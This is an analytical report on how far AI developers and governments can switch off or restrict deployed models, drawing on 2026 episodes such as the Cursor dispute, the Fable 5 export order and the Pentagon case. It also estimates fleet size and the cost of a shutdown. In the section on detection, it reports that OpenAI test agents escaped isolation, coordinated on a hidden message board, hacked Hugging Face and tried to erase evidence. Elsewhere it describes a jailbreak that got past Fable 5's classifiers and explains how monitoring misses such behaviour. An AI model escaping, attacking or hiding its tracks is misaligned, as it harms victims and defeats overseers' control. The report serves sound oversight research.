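The best-documented recent attempt to withdraw a model from another firm's product also involved Cursor, whose main product, a code editor, offers models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date.

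OpenAI explained its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI also said it had a greater responsibility to control how customers used Astra, its next model.

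The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but refused to supply any new models during that time. That restriction probably mattered more to Cursor than the deadline, because Astra came out in September.

Losing the older models would have done Cursor limited damage. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic (International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Customers could still have used the older models with their own OpenAI keys or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. An Anthropic co-founder said his company would keep adding compute for Claude in Cursor (Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). Cursor also had Composer 2 and SpaceX's Grok models.

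The law offered Cursor less help because the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whom a provider drops (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Grok Build now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over how customers may use its models and their output.

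Neither company has published those protections or the financial terms, so outsiders cannot judge how much OpenAI gained. OpenAI may have reversed its decision for commercial reasons. According to Clubic, TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, but neither suggestion is confirmed. OpenAI had the technical means to cut Cursor off and believed it had the contractual right, but it preferred a deal. The dispute was about trust between competitors, so it is only weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a customer were using a model dangerously.

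### How many copies run at once

No developer publishes the size of its fleet, but three numbers give a rough estimate. Let *C* be the number of chips used for inference, *T* the tokens that each chip produces per second for all its users together, and *s* the tokens per second that each copy produces. A copy here means one conversation or one agent at work. Then

copies = *C* × *T* / *s*

About half of the 1.74 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 went to inference, so *C* is about 870,000. OpenAI has not published the other two numbers, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek published them for its own service in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, each equal to one H100e, and produced 168 billion tokens of output, or about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. Each user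 received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each chip ran about 51 copies at once on average. At that rate, OpenAI's inference chips could run about 44 million copies at once.

Uncertainty about throughput affects the result far more than uncertainty about the number of chips. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute, the result ranges only from 32 to 56 million. DeepSeek's model needs little computation because it uses only a small part of its weights for each token, and OpenAI's best models may need several times as much. Agents may also run faster than people can read.

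| Assumption | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per copy | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chips while writing answers, leaving out those that read requests | 1,850 | 21 | 77 million |
| All of DeepSeek's chips, averaged over the day | 1,070 | 21 | 44 million |
| A model that needs ten times as much computation | 107 | 21 | 4.4 million |
| The same model with faster copies | 107 | 100 | 0.9 million |

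Even the last figure may be too high, because a chip usually produces fewer tokens in total when it runs each copy of a model faster. The figures are also calculated as if OpenAI used all its inference chips for text, though it uses some to make images and video.

The low estimates are probably closer to the truth. A fleet of 44 million copies would produce about 56 billion tokens a minute. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, probably counting both input and output tokens. That figure excludes ChatGPT, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that the fleet was a few million copies rather than tens of millions.

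Engineers could stop all these copies together by telling the routers to send no more requests. Many copies would share each set of weights. DeepSeek spread each set over 144 chips when writing answers, and such a group could serve more than 12,000 conversations at once. Arranged in the same way, OpenAI's 870,000 chips would hold about 6,000 sets. Monitoring the copies is harder than stopping them, because 4.4 million copies, each writing 21 tokens per second, would produce about 6 trillion words a day. Software therefore has to do nearly all the monitoring.

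### Finding out in time

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a developer can have the power to switch off its agents without knowing that it should. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, in an environment that was meant to be isolated. It could have stopped them at any moment, since it held the weights and ran the agents itself, and no customers depended on them.

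About 1,200 AI agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and some tried to hide or erase evidence of what they had done (Hindustan Times, *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

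*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, gives a timeline of the incident. The first attempt to leave the test environment came around 9 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had hacked it. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke about it on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

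If these dates are right, OpenAI noticed the escape more than a week after it happened and about five days after the attack had ended, so a faster off-switch would have made no difference. An alarm on 9 July, followed by a stop within the day, could have prevented the whole attack.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI often runs many tests at once, and people familiar with its work told Reuters that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*). The monitoring that OpenAI added afterwards raised an alert when another agent got around its controls in September.

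A developer would find it harder to notice the same behaviour among paying customers. Some of them test computer security for a living, and their requests can look much like an attack. Suppose 700 dangerous agents are hidden in a fleet of 4.4 million copies, and a monitor catches all of them but also flags one harmless copy in a thousand. It would flag about 5,100 copies, of which 4,400 would be harmless. The developer could reasonably suspend those 5,100 copies until someone had reviewed them, which would interrupt about 0.1% of users, but it would have poor grounds for shutting down the entire fleet. A developer that can pause individual sessions can therefore act on much weaker evidence than one that can only switch off everything.

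The victim of an attack may be the first to notice it, as Hugging Face was, but usually cannot tell which company's model is responsible. The victim can block the traffic and fix the flaw in its own security, but to stop the agents it has to find out which company runs them and persuade that company to act. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running on a private copy of an open-weight model, there might have been no such company to contact.

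### The cost of switching off

Even a developer that detects a danger in time may hesitate to shut a model down, because doing so also stops useful work. In the nearest large precedent, which involved ordinary software, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many organisations needed days to recover because staff had to repair machines by hand.

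The harm from losing an AI model depends on what the model does and who could take over its work. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can catch up the next day. If the hospital uses one to decide which emergency scans a doctor should look at first, it needs enough doctors to sort the scans themselves, and it may now employ fewer than when it bought the system.

Switching off a model after an alarm is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *K*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is genuine, *H* is the harm that a shutdown would then prevent, and *K* is the cost of the shutdown. To use invented figures, if *H* is $10 billion and *K* is $500 million, the developer should act once it thinks the alarm is at least 5% likely to be genuine. If a fallback model can do 80% of the work, the cost drops to $100 million and the threshold to 1%. However, the developer may give less weight to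 harm to outsiders than to its own losses. If it counted only its own losses, and stood to lose $500 million in revenue from a shutdown but bear only $1 billion of the harm, it would wait until *p* reached 50%.

An older model from the same developer is the easiest fallback. The shutdown frees the chips needed to run it, and routers can redirect requests without changes to customers' programs, but customers need to have tested the older model on their own work beforehand. It may be no safer if the fault comes from data or training methods that both models share. Retiring a model leaves developers with fewer fallbacks unless they keep its weights ready for emergencies.

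A competitor's model is less likely to have the same fault. A single customer can switch to it fairly easily, but a competitor could not take on all of OpenAI's users at once. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's total compute was just over a third larger than OpenAI's inference compute, and Anthropic needed it for its own customers and research. If OpenAI had withdrawn all its models then, much of the demand would have gone unmet.

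Switching suppliers can also take a long time. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in early 2026. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the department had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers. He reported minimal disruption, though he had reason to present the change as a success. According to MeriTalk, the department and its contractors had until 29 September to remove the last of Anthropic's software. The government was determined to leave and had other suppliers ready, but it still allowed itself months. If a dangerous fault had required the Pentagon to stop using the models overnight, it would have had to do without some of the systems it had not yet moved.

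Good fallbacks make an emergency shutdown less disruptive, but they also make the threat of one less effective. Cursor could treat the loss of OpenAI's models as a minor problem because it had several others to offer. A developer that wants customers to behave more safely has the most influence over those that cannot replace its model, which are also the ones a shutdown would hurt most.

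## What governments can make the companies do

Most governments own few of the chips that run frontier models and none of the weights, so they have to make a company stop or change a model for them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and within hours Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Four months earlier, the government had tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic had refused.

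### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public got Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations so they could find software flaws before attackers did.

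Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rents it chips. Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, and on Thursday its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

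The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, to take both models down, and was given no details of the threat. Officials also claimed that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company denied this to Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

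At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The models were offline by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the call.

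### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls mostly cover goods and technology that leave the country, but under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in California, her employer counts as having exported them to India. The rule does not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

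Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

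The legal basis depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Weights fit the law best, but they never leave the developer's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. The order went further and covered any use of the model. Export law has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access.

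Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Under the department's own rules, potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. The deemed-export rule also excludes compiled software, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code. That weakens one reply the department could make, which is that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to people from all countries.

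Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether the department had followed the consultation process that Congress requires for controls on emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, so the legal question remains open.

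### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that it had never refused and that the jailbreak was minor. It said Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

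Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this ability from attackers, who could run Kimi K2.7 on their own chips.

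Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that a system's defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter with a similar message. Kessler said that the government had done its own evaluation and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". However, Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

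The administration also had older worries about Anthropic. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), it had learned a few weeks earlier that a foreign telecommunications company with suspected links to China had access to Mythos, and it had threatened export controls. Anthropic ended that company's access. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak probably triggered the order but wasn't the only reason for it.

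### The conditions of return

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June by allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said it would restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

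By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

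Anthropic promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, work with officials on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

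### What the shutdown proves

The US government got an entire model fleet shut down with one letter. It did not need to find the servers or deal separately with the cloud companies, because Anthropic controlled the service and could turn it off. The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's call, which is fast enough to respond to many dangers but too slow to stop an attack that takes a few hours.

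This happened quickly largely because Anthropic chose to comply. The company is based in the United States, was preparing to go public, and would have risked criminal penalties by refusing. It had also publicly argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models, though through a fair and open legal process. A developer that ignored such a letter, or persuaded a judge to suspend it, could have kept its model running for days or weeks. The government could then have turned to the cloud companies, but its legal case against them would have been no stronger.

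The shutdown was also too broad for its purpose, because it cut off Americans. Lutnick's letter did not ask for that, but Anthropic could not tell Americans apart from foreigners. The shutdown was too narrow as well, because if Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using a model that officials compared to a weapon. Companies may now build such checks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, suggests working out which foreign employees can reach these models, even indirectly through other software. With better checks, the same order would shut off much less of the deployed AI.

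Other models stayed online, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. That may have been true of its full abilities, but if Anthropic's tests were right, at least one other model matched it on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The order also left the weights with Anthropic, whose American employees could still lawfully use the models for research.

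Such an order would do little against a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own tests when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule about foreign customers would not have stopped them. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the attack. A law written for emergencies could cover internal use and set out who decides and on what evidence, which export law was not meant to do.

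The order may have had a larger effect on other developers. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly ruled out any compulsory licence, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". The government can probably now get many developers to delay a release without sending a letter, at least while they expect it would send one.

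### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Fable 5 order required Anthropic to stop providing something, whereas in the Pentagon dispute the government wanted the company to provide more than it was willing to.

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The department wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use.

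The department also worried that Claude might not work when needed. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, as PJ Media describes in *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that favours the department. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov that accepted more national security work, but it kept the two restrictions. A disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad then increased the department's distrust.

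In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept his terms. He threatened that if it didn't, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make the company comply or declare it a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused, saying the threats contradicted each other because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger. When the deadline came, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Herrera and Nolan, no American company had received that designation before. The designation kept Claude out of the Defense Department and out of contractors' work for the department.

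Because the department had relied on two different statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
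| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had not justified treating Anthropic as a saboteur and had unlawfully punished it for criticising the government's views on AI. The appeals court said it did not dispute her conclusions about the first statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question under the second statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat reports in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude so that it would not do work the department considered necessary and allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

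The appeals court put its ruling on hold, and Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's ruling still stood, and the appeals ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Four days later, while the dispute continued, Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

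The appeals ruling could affect safety measures more widely, because it gives developers who want military contracts a reason to leave out restrictions the Pentagon dislikes. Under the majority's reasoning, building refusals into a model can count as evidence that its developer is a risk to the military supply chain. Yet refusals are one of the few safeguards a developer keeps once its model runs on a customer's closed network. The ruling does not force developers to drop their restrictions, and Anthropic kept its two throughout.

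### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that factories would fill military orders first. Under the act, the president can require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it before its other work. If Anthropic had stopped selling Claude to the Pentagon altogether, the government could probably have used this power to make it resume. The government could also have required Anthropic to serve the Pentagon first when chips were short.

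Hegseth wanted Claude without the two restrictions, which was harder to compel. The Commerce Department's rules under the act allow a company to reject an order for a product it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude and that the restrictions were among its usual terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model with one clause removed from the contract.

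That reply works better for a clause, which can be crossed out without engineering, than for the model itself, because training a model to stop refusing certain requests takes skilled people. The act does not let the president order anyone to take or keep a job, so researchers who objected could resign. Anthropic could also have claimed that forced retraining violated its right to free speech, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Hegseth did not use the act, so no judge had to decide these questions. A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the act faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year, compared with up to 20 years for wilful violations of export controls.

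Two of the act's other powers are more useful for safety. One lets the government demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. The other lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Under the department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to use its facilities for something else. In principle, the government could reserve part of a data centre for defence work or prevent the centre's chips from being used in a particular training run.

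Presidents have rarely used the Defense Production Act's allocation power since the 1950s. In 2020 the Trump administration used it to keep masks and other protective equipment from leaving the country. A president who wanted to use it to halt AI training would have to show that the halt promoted national defence, and a court might doubt that Congress meant a law for speeding up production to be used to stop it. The act is therefore better suited to obtaining AI for the government than to restraining it. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

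### Powers in Europe and China, and the White House accord

The European Union has clearer legal powers over AI models than the United States, but less control over the companies that make the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk.

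A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. But the Commission must give the developer a chance to be heard before fining it, and the developer can appeal to the EU's courts. This process is fairer than Lutnick's letter but will usually be much slower.

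A European order also applies only in the European market. A developer could block users in the EU and serve everyone else as before. It might also never release a model there, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld new versions of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Commission's leverage comes from the size of the market. The Commission can make developers who want European customers test a model properly, but it can't shut down a model that runs in Texas for users in Brazil.

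China's government has more direct control over its own developers. Since August 2023, many companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can also have a service suspended. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company sold shares in New York, and the app did not return until January 2023.

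Chinese developers have also acted together to restrict models already in use. Bloomberg reported that during the university entrance exams in June 2025, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies disabled photo recognition in their chatbots to prevent cheating. It is not public whether the government ordered this. American competitors might hesitate to make such a change together without legal protection.

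China's registration rules apply to services offered to the public and not to research inside a company, so they may not cover a dangerous unreleased model. Chinese officials could stop a developer from publishing its next open-weight model, but they could not recall copies of earlier models that are already abroad.

The White House accord has the weakest legal force of these measures. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and assign responsibility to a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties and no provision for shutting a model down.

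An auditor could still find problems the government would otherwise miss, and officials have shown they will act on bad news. The accord may therefore have more effect alongside the threat of export controls than alone.

| Power | What a government can require | Whom it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | A licence before foreign nationals may use a model | Foreign users of American companies' models | Doubtful legal basis; does not cover American users |
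| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders, reports, allocation of scarce supplies | Companies under US jurisdiction | Probably cannot compel a different model |
| EU AI Act | Documents, tests, safety measures, withdrawal from sale | Models on the EU market | Slow; developers can leave |
| Chinese regulation | Security assessment, registration, suspension | Public services in China | Does not cover published weights abroad |
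| White House accord | Nothing by law | Six companies | No penalties |

### Governments as customers

A government that relies on AI companies may hesitate to use its powers against them. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had decisive leverage over the other. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI and others were willing to replace it. Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was worth only $200 million, about 0.3% of the $65 billion the company had just raised from investors as of June.

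The outcome would probably have been different if every frontier developer had insisted on the same two restrictions. The Pentagon would have had to accept them, test the Defense Production Act in court, or settle for an open-weight model. But a united position would have been hard to maintain, since any developer that dropped the restrictions would have won the contracts.

Companies also have power over governments because they know more about their own models. The White House learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon, which also competes with Anthropic. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted the models banned, but a company could use such a warning to hurt a competitor. Officials who act within about a day, as they did in June, may not have time to check the warning thoroughly. CAISI can test models itself, but it needs developers to give it access. As part of the settlement, Anthropic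 promised to lend the government staff for its tests and to give it a significant amount of compute, so the government's inspectors will depend partly on the company they are inspecting.

The government's need for the models also seems to have influenced the order in which it restored them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so it would be more dangerous in the wrong hands. Yet Lutnick restored it first, for major American companies and government agencies, which could use it to find flaws in their systems. Security experts had complained in their open letter that the ban took "the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If government agencies come to rely on a model every day, officials will find it harder to switch off, even when they have good reason to.

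Other countries' governments have much less influence. Many foreign governments and companies asked for access to Mythos when it appeared in April, and Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for Washington's approval. On 12 June, America's allies lost access to both models along with everyone else and had no formal say in when access would return. Some governments are trying to reduce this dependence by building their own data centres and models.

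## Models and compute beyond the reach of the main holders

People who lose access to a model or to chips can run a model with published weights, steal a closed model's weights, train their own model on the closed model's answers, or use fewer chips until better methods make up for the shortage. Using published weights is the quickest option because someone else has already done the training.

### How far open-weight models trail

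In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. This lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for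 most of 2025.

Other estimates range from three to eight months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different general index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. These figures all measure how long ago a closed model first reached the same score, which can make the open model seem closer to the frontier than it is. The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress, not four.

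The lag also depends on the task. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in web design tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the browser, while the best models did so for about 20. But it finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

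AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Several months may be enough to find and fix a flaw, but attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. Firefox's developers, for example, publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was used to develop attacks from such fixes on the versions people were still using, for about $1,000 per attack.

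### What it takes to run the best open models

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. The 1.56-terabyte download takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, lists the minimum hardware as eight Nvidia B300 chips, eight AMD MI355X chips, or 16 older Nvidia B200s. Eight B300s fit in a single server. The day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack had the model working on 32 H100s, a 2022 chip that was not on the official list, for $64 an hour.

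GLM-5.3 is smaller, and Spheron (2026), which rents out chips, says the model fits on eight Nvidia H200s, or on four if compressed to about half its size. Spheron charged $38.96 an hour for eight H200s in November 2026, or about $28,000 a month. Weaker models need far less hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

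A modest cluster can run thousands of copies at once, counting each conversation or working agent as one copy. Lambda, another cloud company, served 32 requests at a time on 16 B200s, or two copies per chip, each writing about 9 tokens per second. GLM-5.3 needs fewer chips per copy. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on B300* measured about 34,500 tokens per second on each chip, with each user receiving 50 per second. That total includes the tokens the model reads, so the number of copies depends on the share of tokens it writes. In Lambda's test, one token in five was output, but an agent that rereads a long record at every step might write only one in a hundred.

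| Model and chip | Share of tokens written | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on B200s | 1 in 5 | 9 | 2,000 |
| GLM-5.3 on B300s | 1 in 100 | 50 | 7,000 |
| GLM-5.3 on B300s | 1 in 5 | 50 | 138,000 |

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On the middle assumption, running 700 copies of GLM-5.3 would take 100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day at the retail price SemiAnalysis gives. The copies would be less skilled than OpenAI's agents, but a criminal group or a small state could afford them. The millions of H100e that hyperscalers don't hold are far more than enough to run them.

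Nvidia could not prevent it by controlling its own chips either. Kimi K3 runs on AMD's chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists software for running GLM-5.2 on Huawei's.

### Whether hosting sites can hold models back

Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open. The purchase gives the leading chip designer control of the main site for distributing models.

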